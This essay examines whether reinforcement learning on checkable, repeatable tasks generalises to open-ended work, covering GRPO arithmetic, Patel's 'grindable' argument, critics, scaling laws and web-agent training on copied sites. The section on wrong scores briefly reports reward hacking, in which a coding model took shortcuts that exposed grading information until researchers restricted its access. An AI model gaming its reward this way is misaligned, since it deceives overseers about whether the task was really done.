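# Whether reinforcement learning generalises beyond tasks that can be replayed and checked, and what that means for continual learning

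## How models are trained on tasks a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task, the program checks the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this method. In both fields, a program can check the work, and a model can try the same problem as often as the developer's budget allows. Most human work lacks at least one of these features. No program can reliably judge a business plan, and nobody can rerun an election to test a different speech. It is an open question whether the skills a model gains through RLVR carry over to such work. Where they don't, the model might have to learn on the job, as people do.

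### Weights, context and environments

A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set most of these values in pretraining. In each round, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, the model receives text with the last word missing. It predicts the word, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable next time. The training text contains trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

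Context is the text and other input that a model can use during a session, such as a user's question or an attached file. It affects what the model does without changing its weights. A model with a company's style guide in its context can follow the guide for that session, but it won't have the guide in the next session unless someone supplies it again.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, took an existing model, Kimi K2.5, pretrained it further on code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The finished model scored 61.3 percent on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5, but that gain comes from both the further pretraining and the reinforcement learning.

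For the reinforcement learning stage, a developer needs environments, each made up of a task, its scoring and the software in which the model acts during training. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout, and its score is the reward. Some environments are tiny. In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote several hundred of them, including one about paths through a grid. A generator fills a square grid with random digits, and a template turns the grid into a problem, which is to find the smallest sum of digits along a path from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. A short function then computes the correct answer and returns 1 if the model's answer matches it and 0 otherwise. The generator can produce unlimited new grids, including larger ones when the model improves. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides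 more than 100 generators of this sort, with checkers, for subjects from algebra to logic puzzles and games.

### One training step on a coding task

Coding environments are much more complex. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow a training step from start to finish. Each task has a problem statement (such as a bug report), a repository (the folder of code that contains the problem), and a verifier, which runs tests on the code to check whether the problem is fixed.

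The system first makes eight identical copies of the repository and puts each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The same model, with the same weights, works in all eight, opening and editing files, running commands and reading the output. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token partly at random, so one attempt may start with the right file and another with the wrong one. The sandboxes have to be separate because one attempt could otherwise contaminate another or distort its reward, and the system must reset or discard every environment afterwards for the same reason (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026, *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

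In one run that Du and colleagues report, the average attempt lasted about fifteen minutes, and the number of turns per attempt rose from 47 to 83 during training. When the model stops, the verifier runs tests that the model could not see while it worked. The whole attempt then gets a single score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, even if it ran to 90,000 tokens.

Each update to the weights normally draws on several tasks. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), another system for training coding models, uses 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, so every update requires 128 isolated environments running in parallel.

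### From scores to new weights

The training software now has eight scores for each task and has to decide which attempts to encourage, and how strongly. A raw score is a poor guide, because a pass on an easy task says little and a pass on a hard one says a lot. The common solution is to compare each attempt with the others at the same task. This is the group-relative advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

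Here r is the reward of one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. The formula comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, then used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1 (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). An older method, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second model (the critic) to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each attempt with its group's average.

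Suppose two of the eight attempts pass, so the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. These add up to 1.5, and dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Dividing by the group size follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by seven instead gives +1.62 and −0.54, which makes no practical difference.

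The same arithmetic for other results shows how the method treats rare outcomes.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces the only successful attempt at a hard task and strongly discourages the only failed attempt at an easy one.

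To update the model, the software takes each token that the model produced in an attempt and calculates how to shift the weights to make that token more probable in the same context. It then scales the shift by the attempt's advantage, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Text that the model only read, such as the output of a command, is left out of the calculation. Clipping limits the size of any one update. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a recipe for training coding agents, an attempt stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.28 times its old value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times.

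All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If the model spends ten minutes on the wrong file before fixing the bug, the update reinforces the detour along with the fix. The difference the detour makes appears only in the average over many attempts, some with it and some without.

In the first and last rows of the table, the model learns nothing. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. (Du and colleagues add a millionth to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In their run with OpenHands, one of the harnesses that connect a model to its tools, 44.7 percent of groups had identical scores in the first pass through the tasks. This rose to 51.4 percent by the last pass, because the model had learned to solve more of the tasks on every attempt.

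Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidate tasks and removed those that were broken or too simple. They then had a model attempt each remaining task four times, and kept only the 2,699 that it solved at least once but not always. In a pool of tasks that had not been through this last filter, the model never solved 72.7 percent and always solved 13.4 percent. Training on that pool produced no improvement. To be useful for training, a task therefore needs a checker and must also be difficult but solvable for the model at its current level, which changes as training goes on.

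Cursor and *ExecCritic* don't divide by the standard deviation. Cursor's reward includes more than correctness (it also penalises long-winded attempts, for example), and the division can magnify trivial differences. If four of eight correct attempts get a reward of 1.00 and the other four get 0.99 because they ran slightly long, the standard deviation is 0.005. The formula then gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if half the group had failed.

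The method improved Du and colleagues' model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public code repositories, none of which appeared in the training set. The model's score rose from 64.0 to 70.4 percent with the OpenHands harness, and by 5.8 and 9.4 points with two other harnesses.

### When the score is wrong, or people supply it

A model trained this way gets better at whatever raises the score, which can lead to reward hacking, where the model gains a high score in a way the score's designers did not want. Du and colleagues caught their model taking shortcuts that exposed grading information, and responded by restricting network access and hiding each repository's history, which can contain the fix that the task asks for. They also found that the verifier applied the reference solution incorrectly in about 2.5 percent of the tasks they inspected.

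A program can't check the answers to many requests. If a user asks for a kinder version of a letter, for example, two good answers may share hardly any words. Developers handle such requests with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their preferences to score new answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise, so the developer needs a reference answer for every question. In RLHF, the reward model scores the whole response without a reference, and the standard version adds a penalty if the model being trained moves too far from its original version. The rest of the training method can be the same, since group-relative advantages work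 with either kind of score.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls RLVR an improvement on RLHF because it doesn't need human feedback. That is fair for tasks a program can check, but RLVR doesn't apply to other tasks, so commercial developers often use both.

### The laboratories' bet

Training this way takes a great deal of practice. In each of the runs that Du and colleagues report, the model went through 2,699 tasks three times with eight attempts at each, or roughly 65,000 attempts, and gained six to nine points. At fifteen minutes each, the attempts would take nearly two years end to end. Models in training have very low sample efficiency, which means they need a lot of data or experience to reach a given level of skill. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, puts their sample efficiency at a millionth of a human's in his June 2026 essay *The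 next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He gives no derivation there, so the figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

Patel's essay also describes what he takes to be the leading laboratories' central bet. The bet is that training a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will make it a general problem solver, able to work for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. The cost of training would then hardly matter, because the developer pays it once and spreads it over billions of sessions. Patel questions the bet, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has described his company's approach in much the same terms. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that Anthropic builds reinforcement learning environments to get generalisation rather than to teach the model every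 possible skill. He declined to speak for other laboratories.

Amodei argues by analogy with pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of text (mostly fan fiction, as he remembers it) and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by what amounted to a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is on the same path, from mathematics contests to code and now to many other tasks.

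There is some evidence that variety helps. When He and colleagues spread the same number of practice problems over more environments, their model did better on reasoning tests. It also improved at mathematics, which was not part of the training. Its score on problems from a 2024 American contest rose from 9.8 to 14.0 percent. But those tests also have checkable answers, so the result is little evidence of whether variety helps with open-ended work.

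Amodei was very confident about tasks that a program can verify and a little less so about planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel, although he said that models already generalise substantially from the first kind of work to the second. Patel objected that the distinction should not matter much if the models really generalise, since people get good at both. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the bet could fail if AI became extremely good at everything that people put into an environment but still fell short in the world outside, though he thought this unlikely.

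The bet also matters for continual learning, which would mean lasting improvement from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed between versions, so a customer's thousandth session starts from the same weights as the first. Patel uses the term more narrowly, to mean updating the weights from deployment. He considers it a waste that laboratories use 30 to 50 percent of their computing to serve users when this barely improves the model. Optimists about the bet reply that such updates may be unnecessary. They argue that a new employee may need six months to become useful, but if six months of experience fitted into the context, a model could learn the job without changing its weights. Amodei leans the same way, and told Patel that models with a million tokens of context are already very good at learning within it.

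## Why a task must be repeatable as well as checkable

Patel's first reason for doubting the laboratories' bet is the amount of practice that training requires. A program has to check each result, and the model must also be able to attempt the task repeatedly from the same starting point. Patel calls a domain grindable if it allows this. Fixing a bug is grindable because a developer can copy the broken code as often as the budget permits. A court trial ends in a clear verdict, but it isn't grindable because a lawyer can't argue the same case a thousand times to try different openings.

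### Patel's argument

The argument in Patel's June 2026 essay has five premises:

1. A checkable result is not enough for fast progress. Patel's example is computer use, which has improved more slowly than coding even though a program can easily tell whether an order went through.
2. Models learn very little from each attempt, so they need a great many attempts at the same task.
3. Many valuable kinds of work don't allow this. An election campaign depends on the outside world, takes months and happens once. Nobody can replay it with small changes to find out which decision won it.
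4. A model can therefore become good at such work only if its skills carry over from tasks it can practise, or if it learns efficiently from scarce real experience.
5. The skills probably won't carry over far enough.

Patel concludes that models will have to learn on the job, from far less data than they need now. He is least sure how far skills carry over, which he calls an open empirical question. His main evidence is Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they serve users at longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because a developer can fix a mismatch in context length by training on longer contexts, and the mismatch is weak evidence about whether a model that has mastered office tasks could build a business.

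The claims about repetition are easier to test, because they depend mostly on how the training works.

### What "grindable" includes

Patel's term covers at least five properties. A task is resettable if the developer can restore its exact starting state. It is deterministic if the same actions always lead to the same result, and parallel if many attempts can run at once without affecting each other. It is fast if the result arrives soon, and cheap if an attempt costs little money and a failed attempt does little damage. The table shows how these properties apply to four tasks and whether anyone can check the results.

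| | Coding fix | Online purchase | Court case | New business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Yes, by running tests | Yes, from the order record | Yes, but the verdict also depends on the judge and the facts | Partly, from profits years later |
| Resettable | Yes | Only on a copy of the shop | No | No |
| Deterministic | Mostly | On a copy; live prices and stock change | No | No |
| Parallel | Yes | On a copy; live shops block bots | Different cases only | Different businesses only |
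| Fast | Minutes | Minutes | Months or years | Years |
| Cheap | Yes | Yes, once someone has built the copy | No, and a client bears the losses | No |

The online purchase has almost all the properties of a coding fix if a developer has built a copy of the shop, but lacks several of them otherwise. Patel says that building such copies currently takes a lot of labour, and expects AI to take over much of it. So some tasks that a model can't practise repeatedly now become repeatable once someone builds a copy. A court case is harder to copy, because the copy would have to include the judge, the witnesses and the other side's lawyers.

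How long the practice takes depends on how long each attempt takes and how many can run at once. Du and colleagues' model made roughly 65,000 attempts at coding tasks, with many running at the same time. If a lawsuit takes two years, 65,000 lawsuits would take 130,000 years one after another. Running them in parallel would require 65,000 clients willing to hire a beginner. Even then, each case would be different, so the developer could not compare two attempts at the same case.

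### The verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known statement of the idea that checking is what matters. Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

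Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows real quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the record partly reflects which benchmarks people chose to use.

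Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. This is true if the solution is something the model can hand over, such as a program or a proof. For example, Wei describes the task of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, where a model can produce a thousand arrangements and the bad ones do no harm. But the two abilities aren't equivalent if the solution is a course of action. A program can check an online purchase in a second, but by then the model has charged a card, reduced the shop's stock and perhaps triggered its fraud detection, so the next attempt starts from a different state.

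Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, included this property several months before Patel did. In *Verifiability* (2025), he writes that AI improves at tasks it can practise, and that the practice environment must be resettable, efficient (so that many attempts are possible) and rewardable by some automatic process. Patel notes that learning without resets is a known open problem in reinforcement learning. He adds the argument that this problem prevents the laboratories' current method from producing a general worker.

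Checking can be difficult even in coding. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), coding agents can now generate complex solutions easily, and verifying them reliably has become the harder problem. Any verifier only approximates what the user wanted, and training tends to widen the gap. Passing the tests then becomes a less reliable sign that the code is good, however many times the model can attempt the task.

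### Why repetition matters

Group-relative training learns only from mixed groups, those with at least one pass and one failure. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. All G attempts in the group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and all of them pass with probability p^G. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out, the chance of a mixed group is what remains:

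1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99^8, or 92.3 percent. Only about 8 percent of such groups contain both successes and failures. With 1,000 attempts per group, nearly all groups contain both.

| Success rate | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63.2% |
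| 1% | 0 | 7.7% | 47.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0 | 57.0% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The column for a single attempt supports Patel's case most directly. If a task can happen only once, this method learns nothing from it at any success rate, because there is no second attempt to compare with the first.

The rest of the table supports him, with the qualification that a developer can divide the many attempts that hard tasks require among different tasks. A thousand attempts spread over 125 tasks, each with a 1 percent success rate, would produce about ten mixed groups of eight. The model has to attempt each task more than once, but not a thousand times. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, another essay from June 2026, Patel writes that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, but Du and colleagues' model improved with only 24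 attempts at each task over the whole run. The leading laboratories may use many more, but they seldom publish such figures.

Du and colleagues could use so few because they had removed the tasks their model always or never solved. *DRIFT* (2026) shows why this helps: if the success rate is between 20 and 80 percent, at least 83.2 percent of groups are mixed, the figure the formula gives for groups of eight. Without such filtering, most of the practice can be wasted. At the worst point of training in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85 percent of groups had no effect on the weights.

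*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that the model almost never solves within a group of attempts. A model with ordinary group-relative training solved only about 35 percent of the paper's hard problems at least once in 16 attempts. The paper's remedy is to give the model the start of a reference solution and let it finish, with a longer start for harder problems. This turned many of the dead-zone problems into ones the model could learn from. But the method requires a worked solution, and nobody has one for building a new business.

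Some mixed groups are also more useful than others. The previous section's table showed that a lone success among failures gets a very large advantage, but the size of the update depends on the whole group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that this size is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k)) / G for k passes in G attempts. An even split gives 0.5, while ten passes in 1,000 attempts give about 0.1. A thousand attempts at a task this hard will therefore almost always produce an update, but it will be only about a fifth as large as the update from an even split.

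### How much information an attempt carries

A second calculation doesn't depend on groups at all. In *bits per sample* (2025), Patel treats a pass or failure as a message to the learner and asks how much information it can carry. For a success rate p, the answer in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 50 percent this is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no result can carry. At p = 1 percent it is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because the learner could have predicted the failure. If someone instead showed the model the correct answer, which it had given a 1 percent chance, it would receive −log₂(0.01), or 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much.

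Patel adds that a model spends much of its development at low success rates. He assumes that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing, so going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much as going from one in 100 to one in ten. Pass/fail results provide a useful amount of information only towards the end of this process, so the earlier improvement has to come from pretraining.

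The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related calculation per token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, each token can give the model up to 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 bits near the end, when the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single bit, and Ord estimates that a task at the limit of what 2025 models could do took more than a million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing, and the ratio falls as tasks get longer.

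Reinforcement learning works much better than it would if these figures measured learning directly. Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, that a score for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that a bit about whether the task succeeded may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. He suspects that the shortage of information limits breadth, so that a model gets very good at what it practises but gains fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pretraining grew.

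Beren Millidge of Zyphra once accepted Ord's reasoning but has since changed his mind. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he points out that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, sometimes with strong gains within the first ten. He also notes that training a model to copy its own successful attempts works less well, although copying provides a signal on every token. He suggests that the few bits from reinforcement learning are all about succeeding at the task, while most of the bits from next-token prediction are about something else and act as noise. He calls this explanation speculative and gives no figures of his own.

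Millidge's reply answers the claim that reinforcement learning must be slow, and answers it well, but it weakens Patel's case less than it may seem to, because one update can take many attempts. With the 128 attempts per update that *SWE-MiniSandbox* uses, ten updates take 1,280 attempts, which is very few for a coding model but impossible for someone founding companies. Millidge also agrees with Patel that a model needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning can begin. In his view, reinforcement learning can make only small, though very precise, changes to a model, and developers increasingly rely on extra training on similar material beforehand to make the model good enough to start.

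### Which action made the difference

Long tasks add the problem of credit assignment, or working out which of the model's actions caused the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it. Tasks that involve tools or other software often take from ten to more than a hundred turns. In one coding set-up, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Since all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, a fatal mistake in turn 3 counts against every correct turn after it.

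If a task can be repeated, the developer can measure the effect of an action directly. The developer restores the state just before the action, lets the model take that action in one copy and an alternative in another, and continues both to the end. The average difference in results over many such pairs is an estimate of the action's effect. Zhang proves that this estimate is right on average, provided that both copies start from the same state and continue under the same rules. Chance events make the estimate noisier, so the developer needs more attempts, but they don't bias it. If the environment can't be reset, the comparison is impossible. Determinism is therefore the least important of the properties that Patel groups together.

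Records of past attempts cannot replace repeating the task. Zhang proves that a complete log of what an agent saw, did and achieved may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a lawyer wins every case and calls an expert witness in half of them, based on something she notices about the jury that is never recorded. Perhaps she would have lost those cases without the expert, and calling one in the other cases would have done no harm. Or perhaps she would have won every case without an expert, and would have lost the other cases if she had called one. The records would be the same either way. To tell which was true, someone would have to rerun the trials or know what she had noticed about the jury.

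This supports Patel's claim that a developer can't isolate what worked in a campaign or a company, but it doesn't prove that nothing can be learned from them. People learn from elections they can't rerun, presumably because they already know a lot about why voters behave as they do. Patel similarly argues in *bits per sample* that someone who has started several companies has learned a lot, but very little of it from the single bit of whether each company succeeded.

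### Learning from a single attempt

A critic, also called a value function, can replace the group by predicting the score to expect, so no second attempt at the same task is needed. If the critic gives an attempt a 10 percent chance of success, the advantage is 1 − 0.1, or +0.9, if it succeeds and −0.1 if it fails. A critic can also help with credit assignment, because a step that raises the predicted chance of success from 30 to 60 percent has probably helped.

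Yin and colleagues train on 1,024 prompts per update, with one response to each prompt and a critic in place of a group of responses. Their models improved, so training doesn't strictly require several simultaneous attempts at a task from the same starting point. But the run had 60 updates and a pool of only 5,000 prompts, so the model attempted each prompt about 12 times, and the critic learned from more than 61,000 scored responses.

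Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, developed the approach for longer tasks with tools. They note that groups of attempts don't suit environments that allow only one attempt per task. They also report that their method adapted to changing conditions in a simulation of online learning. It performed better than an improved version of group-relative training too. However, a large part of the method is a critic that was trained extensively beforehand.

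Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, tested what happens without that preparation. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems, once with text alone and once with a tool for running code. At the start, their critic's errors varied four times as much as the quantity it was predicting in the text version, and six times as much in the tool version, so a constant guess would have done better. After 100 updates, the model trained with the critic was 9.9 points behind the group-relative one on contest mathematics with text alone, and 6.0 points behind with the tool. After 500 updates, it was only 1.7 points behind with text alone and was 1.4 points ahead with the tool. Bai and colleagues attribute the late lead to the critic's ability to give different credit to different steps. Their method starts with groups and switches to single attempts once the critic is accurate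 enough.

A critic therefore reduces the need to restart a task from the same state, but someone still has to supply the thousands of scored attempts it learns from. These need not all come from the same task. *V0.5* (2026) describes a general value model that supplies a starting estimate when attempts are scarce. A critic trained on many kinds of commercial work might be of some use in a new business, but its estimates could also be wrong there, and with only a few real results nobody would find out quickly.

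### The million-fold gap

Patel says models need so much repetition because their sample efficiency in training is poor. His figure of a million-fold gap with humans comes from a count in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so a million is near the top of the range.

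The main objection to this count is that it omits what people already know when they start a task. A child who hears the word "zebra" has seen animals for years and only has to attach a name to something familiar. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years judging distances and predicting what other people will do. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by altering a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and keys. The average time to finish the game rose from under two minutes to more than twenty.

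Patel anticipates parts of this objection. He estimates that counting everything people see and hear would raise the human total to between tens and hundreds of billions of tokens, which by his own figures would reduce the gap to a factor of roughly a thousand. He replies that deaf and blind people receive much less of this input and are no less intelligent. He also rejects the idea that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The genome is too small to contain an adult's knowledge, but it could still contain a very good starting point for learning. Patel accepts something close to this when he suggests that evolution found the right settings and goals for the learning process.

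Patel's stronger reply concerns skills learned after pretraining. By then the model also has a rich background, so the objection about prior knowledge is much weaker. He writes that an educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while AI developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill. He doesn't offer measurements of people and models learning the same new skill, but Du and colleagues' run gives a sense of scale. The model gained six to nine points from 65,000 attempts. A programmer who fixed ten bugs every working day would need about 26 years to make that many attempts, and we would hope for a larger gain.

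### Would larger models close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach the same level of performance, and the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, against Patel's estimate of 5 trillion weights for a leading model. Some people therefore expect size to close the gap. Patel answers with a scaling law from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla paper. He states only the result, but the derivation is short. The law is

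L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to many training runs, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the error is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The error due to limited size is then β/α, or 0.82, times the error due to limited data, so the two add up to 1.82 times the error due to limited data.

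Now suppose the model has unlimited weights. The term A/N^α disappears, and the term B/D^β can grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the model any worse overall. The amount of data can therefore fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

This is the basis of Patel's "factor of ~10". A model with 20 times as many weights, enough to match the number of synapses in his comparison, would need about 4.5 times less data.

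Patel says that other constants would not change the nature of the result, and the formula supports this over a wide range. If α and β were equal, the saving would be 2^(1/β). A thousand-fold saving would require a β of 0.1 and a million-fold saving a β of 0.05, both far below the fitted value. The saving depends more on the starting point. Developers often train a fairly small model on much more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to serve. A model trained on 100 times the recommended amount could in theory save a factor of about 140, though most of that saving would only remove the excess data.

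So scale alone is very unlikely to close a gap of a thousand or more, if the law holds for models much larger than those in the original experiments. But the law describes models trained in the usual way on ordinary text, so it doesn't limit what a different training method could achieve. Patel himself concludes that humans are on a different curve. The law also measures how much data a model needs to learn to predict text from scratch, not how many attempts a trained model needs to learn a new job. A trained model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a few examples in its context.

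### Which premises survive

Checking is still not enough, however quickly computer use improves, because group-relative training learns nothing from a single attempt. The premise about real-world work also holds for court cases, elections and new businesses, where a developer can't restore the starting state and results arrive too slowly for thousands of attempts. It is weaker for work such as online shopping, where the obstacle is the cost of building a good copy.

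Patel is right that models need a great many attempts in total, but he overstates how many they need at any single task. A few dozen attempts at each of several thousand tasks can be enough, and a model with a good critic can learn from one attempt at a time. His explanation, that models have poor sample efficiency in training, is sound, although the million-fold figure isn't a reliable measure of it. Even a hundred-fold gap would rule out learning to run a business by trial and error, because the model would have to start thousands of businesses.

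Patel's argument is weakest where it treats skills that carry over and efficient learning from scarce experience as alternatives. The two are linked, because the number of attempts a model needs depends on how well it does at the start. A model with a 1 percent success rate needs 178 attempts to have an 83 percent chance of producing both successes and failures, while one with a 20 percent success rate needs eight. Practice on other tasks could therefore greatly reduce the experience a model needs to learn a new kind of work, even if that practice alone fell well short of making it good at the work.

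## Computer use as a test of the argument

Computer use means operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It is Patel's main example of work that a program can check but a model can't easily practise, since Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. He thinks this is an underrated reason computer use lagged behind coding, and predicts that models will get much better at it once AI can build faithful copies of common websites and applications.

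### Practice on live websites

Live websites do make benchmark tasks harder to run. *WebHarbor* (2026), a November project that rebuilt 153 websites, also ran two existing benchmarks on the live web. Bot detection blocked about 38 percent of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and site changes had made 22 percent of the tasks in WebVoyager out of date.

But models can practise on live sites. Another group had already used reinforcement learning to train OpenWebRL-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites. The *WebHarbor* team took the version of that model from just before its reinforcement learning and trained it with the same method on copies of websites instead. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed.

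| Benchmark | Before practice | After practice on live sites | After practice on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena (self-hosted sites) | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebHarbor's own test (copies) | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

On the first two benchmarks, practice on live sites produced most of the improvement. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all the models compared, 128 only require looking something up. This leaves the site unchanged, so the next attempt starts from practically the same state. The other two benchmarks include more tasks that change something, such as an account or an order. On those benchmarks, the model that had practised on live sites did worse than before, while the one that had practised on copies improved slightly.

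The comparison is imperfect because OpenWebRL's scores on the live benchmarks are self-reported, the sites may have changed since they were measured, and the practice tasks differed. Still, it suggests that Patel's checkout example is representative of tasks that alter a website, but not of computer use in general.

### How a coding agent copies a website

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, March 2026) describes the whole process of copying a website and training an agent on the copy. It appeared three months before Patel's essay.

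A coding agent running on GPT-5.2 starts from screenshots of the real site. It writes the pages, the program behind them and a database of made-up content, such as apartments for rent. It also writes scripts to start and reset the copy, and commands for querying the database directly. Then it opens the copy in a browser, tests it and fixes what doesn't work.

Next, a language model writes tasks for the site. For example, one task is to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and minimum monthly rent of the first. For each task, the model also writes a short program that finds the answer by querying the database. Running the program shows whether the task is possible, and the program's output becomes the answer key.

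The model in training sees only the browser. When it stops, a checker compares its answer or the final state of the database with what the task required, and returns pass or fail. The reset script then restores the database for the next attempt. On average, building a site and its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60.

Chae and colleagues report 149 copied sites with 7,400 tasks. Four graduate students each inspected 15 examples and found that about 90 percent of the sites' functions worked, although search worked only 81 percent of the time. They found that 90 percent of the tasks were possible, but the checkers judged only 76 percent of the tasks correctly. The most common cause of the checkers' errors was a reset that filled the database with different random content, so the answer key no longer matched the site. Running the answer program again fixes this, but the error shows how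 exact a reset has to be. In one analysis, the process failed altogether for 39 of the 136 sites, most often because the agent hadn't written the tasks or a working start-up script.

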